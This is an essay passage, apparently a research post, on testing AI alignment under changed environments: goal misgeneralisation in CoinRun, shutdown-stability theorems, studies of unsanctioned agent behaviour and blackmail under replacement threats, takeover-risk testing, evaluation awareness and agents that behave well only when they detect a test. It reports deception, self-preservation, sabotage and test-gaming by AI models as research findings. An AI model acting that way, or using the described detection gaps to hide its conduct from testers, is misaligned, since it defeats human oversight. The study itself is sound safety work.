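$$\text{for all } x \in X:\ \text{the system does not engage in misaligned behaviour on } x$$

and differ only in the set X. For practical alignment, X contains the inputs that the system will in fact receive. For full alignment, it contains every physically possible input. Carlsmith's example of a physically possible event is a nuclear bomb, an asteroid ten kilometres wide and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. A change in the laws of physics is not in the set.

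Carlsmith counts as input only what reaches the system through its intended channels, so the invoice agent receives the same input in the saboteur's world as in the ordinary one. However much the tester changes the world, she tests the agent under new conditions only if the change affects that input.

Carlsmith also describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it send power to only one of them during certain storms. This system isn't fully aligned, but it is practically aligned if no such storm ever comes. Practical alignment therefore depends on an agent's circumstances as well as on the agent, and a change in the weather could end it without changing anything in the system. A change in circumstances can also make an agent practically aligned. The agent that hides gaps of more than 70 euros becomes practically aligned if the company sends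 all invoices with such gaps straight to an accountant, provided the agent does nothing else wrong.

Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. Full alignment is attractive because it doesn't rely on anyone predicting or controlling the inputs. He considers it at least a warning sign if a system's objectives would lead it to harm its developers in some possible circumstances. But full alignment doesn't require the system to share all its designers' values or handle every situation. A cleaning robot that shuts down safely or asks for help when something unplanned happens could be fully aligned without knowing anything about its owner's politics.

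It becomes harder to say what counts as misaligned, though, as the set of inputs widens. Misaligned behaviour has to be unintended, and Carlsmith notes that designers may have had no intentions about how a robot should react to an asteroid.

### Moving the coin

The tester can't run the agent on every possible input, and she doesn't know which ones it will receive, but she can look for inputs where objectives that normally lead to the same actions lead to different ones. An agent whose objective is an accurate ledger and one whose objective is a ledger with no open items may behave identically as long as every invoice has its documents. If a delivery record is missing, the first should pass the invoice to an accountant, while the second has a reason to mark it as checked.

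The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experimenters used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, to train agents to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The experimenters call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their abilities in the new environment without pursuing the intended goal.

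An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the experimenters also calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such a baseline matters. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the study, it is plausible that the standard agent was merely better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Without the baseline, its score might have suggested that it wanted coins but was clumsy. Likewise, if the invoice agent passes on some of the invoices with missing records, a tester needs to know how many an agent indifferent to accuracy would pass on.

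Moving the coin still left more than one explanation for the agent's behavior, because an agent would run past the coin whether its goal was to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The trained system also contained a "critic", a part that estimates future reward, whose estimates were highest for positions just before the wall. A tester who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

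In another experiment, an agent had learnt to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The experimenters then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not settled whether the colour or the shape mattered. A changed environment can reveal a gap in what the designers specified as well as a fault in what the agent learnt.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by testing whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward function or if it is a "device" following a fixed rule with no goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation.

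They tried this in a small grid world, scoring each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's path, so a lower score means a better fit. For an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, the goal-pursuit explanation scored 14.1 and the device explanation scored 30. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point, goal pursuit scored 72 and the device scored 69. The method needs a prior probability for every candidate objective, the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It also quickly becomes impossible to compute in larger environments.

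### Policy, objective or training method

"Keeping the agent the same" can mean three things. The tester can keep the policy, so that the agent responds to the same history in the same way. She can keep the objective and suppose the agent plans again for the new environment. Or she can keep the training method and let the developer retrain the agent. The CoinRun agent gives a different result in each case.

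| What stays the same | What happens when the coin moves |
|---|---|
| Policy | The agent runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| Objective | An agent that wants the coin finds a new route to it, and one that wants to go right still goes right |
| Training method | An agent that also trains on levels with moved coins can learn to go for the coin |

The last row describes another result from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent pursued the coin far more reliably when they put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. These results are encouraging about the training method, but they don't help anyone still using the original agent.

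Some agents learn while they work, so changing the environment can change the agent too. *CoinRun* also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without rewards. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. To keep the policy fixed, a tester has to turn off such learning or treat what the agent has learnt as part of its input.

The invoice agent's weights don't change during a run, so a test normally holds its policy fixed. If that policy includes planning, the agent can pursue an old objective by new means. For example, the company might install ledger software with a new status, "disputed", that removes an invoice from the open list. An agent whose objective is to have no open invoices could then dispute every difficult one, although it never did so in the old software.

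### When a small change preserves shutdown

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that is safe in one environment remains safe in a similar one. "Safe" means that the agent eventually shuts down. They first study agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function, which amounts to holding the objective fixed or nearly so, and then agents with a fixed policy.

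Their environments consist of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. Once it enters a shutdown state, it can't leave.

For the nearly optimal agents, they assume that in environment M, every policy within ε of the best achievable value reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. They prove that there is then some distance δ such that, in any environment closer to M than δ, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem's one condition is that every other state in the new environment must differ from every shutdown state by a distance of more than √δ, which is 0.01 if δ is 0.0001.

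Two states are similar, by their measure, if each action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar states:

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \big\{ c_R\,|R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + c_T\, W_d(P(s_1,a), P(s_2,a)) \big\}$$

R is the reward and P gives the probabilities of the next states. W_d measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The constants c_R and c_T add up to 1 and set how much the present counts relative to the future.

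Without the condition the theorem is false, because the new environment may contain a state in which the agent "plays dead". This state looks like shutdown, but one action in it gives a tiny reward and a tiny chance δ of returning to work. Suppose δ is 0.001, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c_R and c_T are 0.1 and 0.9. The state is then at most about 0.01 away from real shutdown, and a smaller δ brings it closer. An agent that keeps taking this action stays there for 1,000 steps on average, so someone who watched it for 50 steps would probably conclude that it had shut down.

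Gunter and colleagues correctly say that nearly optimal policies never reach shutdown in this environment, but no policy can, because every path that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the imitation. The agent's objective affects only what it does after it gets there. An optimal agent leaves because it gains something by leaving, while an agent with no use for further reward could stay forever. Similarly, the company might switch to software that suspends finished agents instead of ending them. The tester would then have to check whether the off switch still works before concluding anything about the agent.

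Sudden losses of this kind don't occur when the policy is fixed. Gunter and colleagues represent a language model's situation by its activations, and assume that its output probabilities change only gradually as the activations change. They measure a change of environment by how far it shifts the activations and the probabilities of moving between states. By this measure, redirecting every path that led to shutdown so that it leads to an imitation of shutdown is a large change.

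They prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

where |S_safe| is the number of shutdown states and λ is roughly the chance that a run continues for another step. If there is one shutdown state and λ is 0.9, a typical run lasts about 10 steps and the multiplier is 110. A change of size 0.0001 then lowers the probability of shutdown by at most about 1 percentage point. If λ is 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change could lower the probability by 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Since each fragment of text counts as one step, a run of 10,000 fragments would have a multiplier of about 100 million.

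Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use and that an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent "safe" after a million steps on average, whatever it does in the meantime. I take the theorems mainly as a warning that the effects of a small change in environment depend on what stays fixed and how one measures "small".

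### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Experiments can test the effects of changes much too large for these theorems. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested 23 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It collected 628,653 samples across 11 simulated workplaces. In each, the model had an opportunity for "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI, or classifying a security alert about an AI as spam. The experimenters avoid the word "misaligned" because other explanations, including confusion, often fit what they saw.

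They varied 12 factors independently of each other. They call six of these strategic, because they affect what a goal-directed system would gain from misbehaving:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces replacement or another threat
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
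- whether its reasoning is private

The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misalignment or to act independently. Another language model judged each run against a description of the specific behaviour.

The study focuses on how each factor changes the rate, because an overall rate depends heavily on the choice of workplaces. Opus 4.5, for example, behaved in an unsanctioned way in 6% of runs in one workplace and 14% in another, but never in 2,794 runs across the other nine. The main statistical model adds up the effects of the factors:

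$$\text{odds of unsanctioned behaviour} = \exp\big(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})\big)$$

Each F is the setting of one factor, each c is the effect of that setting, and b is a baseline for the model and workplace. The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A rise in probability from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%.

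The largest effects came from a stated goal, a conflict of goals, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Threats had less consistent effects, and the effects of human review and of whether the action would work were even less consistent. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the statistical model could explain, and for most AI models their share was between 30% and 70%. This share didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, but more capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflict.

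Järviniemi and colleagues built on *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues found models resorting to blackmail in simulated settings when threatened with replacement. Both studies found that goal conflict and threats increase bad behaviour, but the behaviour in the newer study was often much milder, and some of it may have been harmless. In one workplace, the user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification, which the researchers counted as unsanctioned behaviour.

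Three of the four largest effects in *Propensity Inference* come from the system prompt, which contains the stated goal and both sorts of instruction. If the prompt counts as part of the agent, those three effects come from comparing different agents, and only the fourth, goal conflict, comes from changing the environment. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) similarly lists ethical guidelines in the system prompt as one of five environment variables.

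How the experimenters found their environments also matters, because the first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour and were modified until some appeared. If a tester adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the misbehaviour will probably decrease even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because she selected the version with the threat for its bad results. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They accept that their results may still not apply to ordinary use, especially as some outputs stated that the model was being tested.

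### Changing two things at once

Adding up the effects of single factors can miss a danger that appears only when two of them occur together. Suppose that the invoice agent makes a false mark in the following percentages of runs (the numbers are invented):

| | Accountant available | Accountant away |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 2% | 3% |
| Deadline tonight | 3% | 30% |

A tester starts with no deadline and an available accountant. The rate rises from 2% to 3% if she only adds a deadline, and also if she only makes the accountant unavailable. She would predict a rate of 4% for both changes together by adding the increases, or about 4.5% by multiplying the odds, as the statistical model above does. The actual rate with both changes is 30%. Perhaps the agent normally passes difficult invoices to the accountant or leaves them for the next day, and only cuts corners when it can do neither.

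Running all four combinations reveals the problem, but the tester also has to analyse them correctly. If she has the same number of runs of each and fits a model that only adds up the separate effects, it estimates rates of about 0.5%, 4.5%, 4.5% and 28.5%. The estimate for the dangerous combination is close, but the model implies that a deadline alone multiplies the odds of a false mark by almost 9, when the true figure is about 1.5. Adding a term for the combination corrects this.

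Järviniemi and colleagues varied their factors together, so their data contain many combinations, but their main statistical model has no terms for those combinations. This matters for their finding that it made little difference whether an unsanctioned action would work. They take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, while noting that the models may not have noticed the difference. But if a model misbehaves to protect itself, whether its action will work should affect its behavior mainly when it is under threat. That effect could look small when averaged over runs with and without a threat.

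The settings of the 12 factors can combine in 7,372,800 ways, which is too many to test them all, and the study averages about 2,500 samples for each pairing of a model with a workplace. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to examine closely, and a theory of why an agent might misbehave is a good guide. For example, a tester worried about self-preservation would combine threats to the agent with effective ways of resisting them.

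### Changing what the humans want

Most tests hold the users' wishes fixed, so they can't distinguish an agent that does what its users want because they want it from one that happens to want the same thing. Carlsmith points out that Christiano's definition of alignment requires the first kind, which has something like a hypothesis about what the users want and acts on it. To tell the two apart, the tester has to change what the users want.

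A proposal called non-obstruction turns this into a standard. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of possible human goals if switching it on leaves people no worse off, for any goal in the set, than they would be without it:

$$\text{for every goal } P:\quad V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off})$$

V_P is how well people would do by the standard of P if they pursued P as skilfully as they could. Its supporters call this a kind of counterfactual alignment because it concerns goals that people might have had.

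Suppose the company could want to pay suppliers early to get discounts, or late to keep its cash. Without the agent, its staff would score 5 out of 10 on either goal. An agent that always pays early raises their score to 9 if they want to pay early, but lowers it to 2 if they want to pay late. An agent that follows the payment date they enter raises it to 8 either way. While the company wants discounts, the first agent scores higher, but only the second is non-obstructive. The test holds the agent's policy and the staff's skill fixed and lets the staff's actions change with their goal. If their actions stayed the same too, the agent could not learn what they wanted.

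The goal conflicts in *Propensity Inference* come close to such a test. Several of its workplaces contain messages about a change in the company's strategy, while the agent's prompt may still give it the old goal. The agent may then have to depart from that goal to do what the humans now want.

Someone still has to choose the set of goals, which should presumably exclude torture and can't include the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. The standard can also forbid useful advice. Suppose the staff can't tell which of two goals they have, and the agent knows a plan that serves one of them much better and the other 1% worse. Under a strict reading of the standard, the agent isn't allowed to recommend that plan.

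Non-obstruction also judges outcomes, so an agent would fail if switching it on set off a bomb by a freak accident. This raises the problem of the saboteur and the hospital again. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse non-obstruction alongside shutdown instructability, which they prove implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, the retention of human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to users. As Gunter and colleagues summarise the definition, the agent must obey a shutdown command, make sure that people give the command when letting it continue would be expected to do harm, and make sure that shutting down is never harmful.

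### Situations too dangerous to create

Under some conditions, running the test could itself cause the disaster. In a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue, for instance by escaping human control. Developers who rely on the system's motives for safety are trusting it not to go rogue in these situations. To test this directly, they would have to give it a real opportunity, and if it took over, they couldn't correct the mistake and try again.

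Every safe test therefore holds one factor fixed, namely that a takeover would fail. In terms of the two-by-two table, the tester may be able to measure three cells while the fourth stays blank. Suppose the columns show whether the agent has a conflict of goals with its developers, and the rows show whether it could defeat them. She could find rates of 2%, 3% and 3%, and still not know whether the last is 4% or 30%. (She may not be able to measure even three, because giving an agent the power to defeat its developers is dangerous whether or not she has noticed a conflict.)

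Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one, and he notes that engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing the whole mission. He adds that an AI system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every possible one. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, repeats this point, which is practical alignment restricted to dangerous inputs.

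Testers can also learn a lot from safe inputs. If they find an agent blackmailing people in a simulation, they can run thousands of variations to isolate the cause, which nobody could do with a human employee. They can study how its behaviour changes when it gains some power, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks this evidence would be much more useful if developers could first ensure that the agent follows instructions on safe inputs and isn't faking its good behaviour. A staged opportunity for takeover could also help if the agent couldn't distinguish it from a real one.

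Other conditions would be safe to test, but developers can't produce them. For example, they may want to know how an agent would act in a world where someone has cured cancer or broken a widely used form of encryption, but they can't give it convincing evidence of either. Some safe inputs also become dangerous as agents become more capable. A conversation with a tester is harmless if the agent is a poor manipulator, but it might be dangerous if the agent could talk the tester into almost anything.

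## When the agent's belief that it is being tested also changes

Developers learn little from a staged opportunity for takeover if the agent can see that they staged it. Tests of ordinary behaviour have the same problem. An agent's input contains clues about what kind of situation it is in, so a tester who changes the environment may also change whether the agent believes it is being tested. If the agent then behaves differently, the tester can't tell which change caused it.

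Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. "Belief" here is only shorthand for whatever state of the model makes it treat the setting as a test.

### Two paths to the same behaviour

The causal diagram connects the environment, the agent's belief that it is being tested, and its behaviour. The environment affects behaviour directly, because an agent with a deadline and nobody to ask has more reason to cut corners. It also affects the belief, because the same deadline may look contrived. The belief in turn affects behaviour, because an agent that suspects a test may check more carefully. The belief also has causes outside the environment, such as what the model learnt in training about how researchers build tests.

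| The tester changes | She holds fixed | She measures |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Neither belief nor behaviour | Both paths together |
| Environment | Belief | The direct path |
| Belief | Environment | The effect of the belief |

In the earlier example, the invoice agent made false marks in 2% of runs on a quiet day and in 30% with a deadline and no accountant. Suppose those rates apply only when it believes the work is ordinary, and that they fall to 1% and 3% when it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects a test in 10% of the quiet runs and 80% of the pressured ones. The tester would then measure rates of 1.9% and 8.4%, a rise of 6.5 percentage points. If suspicion had stayed at 10%, the rate under pressure would have been 27.3%, a rise of 25.4 points.

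Holding the belief fixed also means choosing a value for it. With suspicion at 80% in both settings, the rise is only 7.2 points.

The figure the company should use depends on where the suspicion comes from. If a real deadline with no accountant would make the agent just as suspicious, 8.4% is a good forecast. If the extra suspicion came from something artificial in the simulation, such as suppliers who all write in the same style, the forecast should be closer to 27.3%.

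The tester can't isolate the effect of the belief just by sorting runs according to whether the agent mentions a test. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave harmful requests to three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them, QwQ-32B, carried out 16.4% of the requests when its reasoning suggested a test and 38.8% when it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests in the second group were simply less harmful. A very harmful request could well cause both suspicion and refusal, so the difference doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer.

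### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

An agent may suspect it is being tested because it notices that its task is unlikely, or that its environment is unconvincing, for instance when a tool returns something no real tool would. The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study separates these two causes. Souly and colleagues started from records of their own staff using Claude Code for everyday work. A model summarised the task in each record, and they ran these tasks again in the same simulated environment as the sabotage scenarios.

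| | Real use | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | Staff records | The same tasks, run again |
| Opportunities for sabotage | No data | The sabotage scenarios |

The two cells in the top row differ in environment, and the two in the right-hand column differ in task. To measure whether a model recognized evaluations, the testers showed it two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Alternatively, they loaded one transcript as if it were the model's own conversation, then asked whether it was an evaluation. They also searched the models' reasoning and outputs for unprompted mentions of a test.

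On everyday tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated transcript from a pair. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. That figure may overstate how well it recognised the simulation. The real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from the model doing the judging, so Opus 4.5 could have picked up on a difference in style. The simulation also improved on Petri, the open-source testing tool it was built on. Sonnet 4.5 rated the simulated transcripts as less like an evaluation than Petri's in 74% of comparisons.

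Every model tested on the sabotage scenarios (GPT-5 was not) judged them to be more like an evaluation than the staff records were, and the models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. Souly and colleagues conclude that they have mostly dealt with suspicion caused by the environment, but not with suspicion caused by the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which studied open models in blackmail scenarios like those Lynch and colleagues devised, also found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario.

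Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does little damage to a test if the agent will meet the same tasks in real use, since it would be suspicious there too. That argument works for the everyday tasks but is less reassuring for the sabotage scenarios, because models probably don't yet do such sensitive work. Once a company routinely gives an agent that work, the task will give it little reason to suspect a test, and the agent may take the task more seriously than it did when tested.

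The study also found that threatening the pre-release Opus 4.5 with replacement made it more suspicious, but removing the threat did not change the overall refusal rate. The threat may not affect refusals, or it may push them one way directly and the other way through suspicion, so that the two effects cancel out.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Across the sabotage study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Mentioning a test doesn't mean a model believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning.

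The opposite error, in which the agent recognizes a test without mentioning it, is harder to catch. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's comparison of Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, the newer model identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5%. But its rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who looked only at mentions would have concluded that awareness was declining.

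Some companies also show outsiders only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Alternatively, researchers can look for the belief with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats fairly well. But its scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in activation space predicted these mentions at least as well.

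A probe may also be detecting something other than the agent's belief that it is being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. It mistook 94.5% of everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions for evaluations, and identified none of the evaluation prompts written as casual conversation, because it had learnt to recognise the format. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose mistook only 7.2% of the rewritten requests for evaluations and identified all of the casual evaluation prompts. However, those prompts all came from a single dataset, which the new probe may have learnt to recognise instead.

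To check such methods, researchers need a model whose belief they already know. Donnelly and colleagues trained one to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while leaving tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best versions of three different methods had median scores between 0.63 and 0.72. None was reliable, even though the model mostly responded to obvious cues such as multiple-choice formats. (The sign appeared much less often on harmful requests, so it isn't a complete record of what the model recognised.)

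### Changing the belief and leaving the setting alone

The easiest way to isolate the effect of the belief is to change the belief directly. Experimenters can tell the model whether it is in a test, edit its reasoning, or steer it by adding a chosen vector to its activations. Some get a similar effect by editing the weights.

Telling the model whether it is being evaluated is simple and can have a large effect. On a set of harmful requests, Donnelly and colleagues' model printed its sign 5.0% of the time by default, 94.3% when told it was being evaluated, and never when told it was not. Describing the setting as "deployment" had a much weaker effect than saying it was not an evaluation, perhaps because people can also evaluate a deployed model. Adding any such statement also changes the input and so, strictly speaking, the setting, and a model might treat the statement as a hint about how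 it should behave.

Experimenters can leave the prompt unchanged and edit the model's reasoning, inserting or deleting sentences about being tested before letting the model continue. Donnelly and colleagues report that Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (September 2025), and that it changed how often models took covert actions. They also report that Knecht and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

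These results could both be right, since the models and tasks differed. But editing the reasoning may also fail to change the belief. Deleting "this looks like a test" leaves the input unchanged, including every clue that prompted the sentence, so the model may go on treating the setting as a test without mentioning it. Inserting the sentence may do more than change the belief, because it also interrupts the model's reasoning with something it might never have written.

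Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations against patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, although the same patterns may also help the model notice that a request is harmful. If so, suppressing them would increase misbehaviour in real use as well.

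Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment shows how hard such results are to interpret. They edited 800 rows of each model's weights to raise or lower its awareness of tests, then asked the model to use a tool for harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. Each task had one version with a real university and one with an invented "Test University". Changing the university changes the environment, and the edit is meant to change the belief, so the experiment includes both comparisons in the causal diagram. The figures are the percentages of tasks each model carried out.

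| Model | Edit | Real university | Invented university | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 36.2 | 69.7 | 33.5 |
| | Less aware | 28.8 | 53.0 | 24.2 |
| | More aware | 56.3 | 85.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 20.1 | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| | Less aware | 41.8 | 68.0 | 26.2 |
| | More aware | 22.2 | 42.2 | 20.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 12.0 | 20.8 | 8.8 |
| | Less aware | 9.4 | 15.4 | 6.0 |
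| | More aware | 27.5 | 40.2 | 12.7 |

The gap between the universities never closes. One explanation is the direct path, since a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist does less harm than one from a real university. Another is that the edit didn't hold the belief at the same value for both universities.

Making the models more aware raised compliance in all three, though only slightly in Qwen3. This is the opposite of what the sorted runs of QwQ seemed to show, although the tasks were different. Making the models less aware lowered compliance in two of them but roughly doubled it in Qwen3, so both edits raised compliance in Qwen3. If the edits had only moved the model along a single scale of suspicion, one would expect them to have opposite effects, unless compliance is lowest at a middling level of suspicion. Part of the effect may come from damage done by the edit. The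 edits towards less awareness were allowed to be up to five times as strong as the others, and an edit of equal strength in an unrelated direction would be a useful control.

Models can also have different kinds of suspicion. The same edits changed how often the models treated a request as fictional, which is different from thinking that someone is testing them. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also distinguishes a model that thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from one that thinks the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first framing than with the second. A method that suppresses both beliefs could raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common before.

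Steering may also leave much of the belief in place. Donnelly and colleagues' model printed its sign on 99.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions. Steering it towards deployment reduced this only to 90.6%, while a sentence saying that this was not an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%. If a tester steers an ordinary model and its behaviour doesn't change, she may not have shown that the belief is irrelevant, because the steering may have failed to change the belief.

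The method can work when the belief is simple. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to add notes about data types to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards believing it was deployed reduced the notes. The experimenters knew which result would count as success because they had trained the model to behave differently in the two settings. Someone testing an ordinary model usually doesn't know this.

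### Taking real work for a test

An agent can also make the reverse mistake and assume that its actions have no real consequences when they do, most obviously when an evaluation is misconfigured. Suppose a tester means to connect the invoice agent to a copy of the ledger but connects it to the real one. The agent thinks this is only an exercise and marks an invoice as checked without looking at it, and the company pays a bill it doesn't owe.

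The damage is real, but how much it reveals about the agent depends on what the agent believed about the setting. If nothing in its input differed from a properly isolated test, it would have made the same change in a copy of the ledger. The tester has then learnt that her safeguards failed, but no more about the agent than she would have learnt from the intended test. If the agent had received clear signs that the ledger was real, such as a reply from an actual supplier, and had carried on anyway, she would have evidence of how it behaves when it has reason to think the consequences are real. To tell these cases apart, she would have to examine its reasoning wherever such a sign appeared, allowing for the possibility that it recognised the sign without mentioning it.

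The agent's mistaken belief that nothing was at stake does not fully excuse it either. This ignorance makes the false mark different from deliberate fraud. But if the company wants its agent to make honest checks in exercises too, the agent's willingness to skip one is still unintended and may come from its objectives.

### Agents that no finite test can tell apart

If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, how much can any test show? Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

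1. The tester sees only behaviour, and only on a finite set of histories.
2. An agent's actions may depend on a signal z that carries some information about whether this is a test.
3. The agents she is considering include two that behave identically on every history in the tests, whatever value z takes there, but differently on other histories.

He proves that no behavioural result from these tests can then tell the two agents apart. For an agent θ in a test E, the probability of a transcript h, added up over the possible values of the signal, is

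$$\Pr(h \text{ from } \theta) = \sum_{z} \Pr(z \text{ in } E) \cdot T(h) \cdot A_\theta(h, z)$$

T is the probability that the test supplies the observations in h, given the agent's actions. A is the probability that the agent takes those actions, given the observations and the signal z. Only A depends on which agent is taking the test, and A is the same for both agents on these histories. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both agents, so no number of repeated tests would tell them apart.

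The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would also hold for agents that ignored the signal, such as a recorded table that behaves well on the tested histories and badly elsewhere. The signal matters because it can defeat the tester's defence against such tables, which is to use many secret batches. If all her batches share some feature that real work lacks, new batches won't expose an agent that responds to that feature.

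Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all the test layouts. One agent always takes the safe path, while the other takes it only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed in 0.009% of cases and the second in 0.008%. In a second set of layouts, where guardrails appeared half the time, the first failed in 0.024% and the second in 48.4%.

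He also trained a small Llama model to have such a switch. It learned to output the label "refuse" when told in its prompt that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was deployed, and it made no errors on requests it hadn't seen before. But the switch depended heavily on exact wording. When he paraphrased the statements about evaluation and deployment, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in about two thirds of all cases.

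One objection to the theorem is that training favours simple policies, so agents with such a switch may be too rare to worry about. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and standard methods were enough to produce one. But he trained the switch in on purpose, so his model is little evidence of how often ordinary methods create such an agent unintentionally, though it shows that they can create one. He doesn't claim that an agent that passes its tests is probably deceptive, or that testing is useless. A failed test still rules out both agents in the theorem, and a passed test rules out every agent that would have failed it.

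The first assumption can be relaxed if the tester can read the agents' activations. She might then tell the two agents apart if they compute their identical actions in different ways. She would still have to know which differences matter, since two equally safe models can also compute things differently. The weak results on Donnelly and colleagues' model suggest that present methods can't yet reliably detect even a model's recognition of a test, let alone a plan to exploit it.

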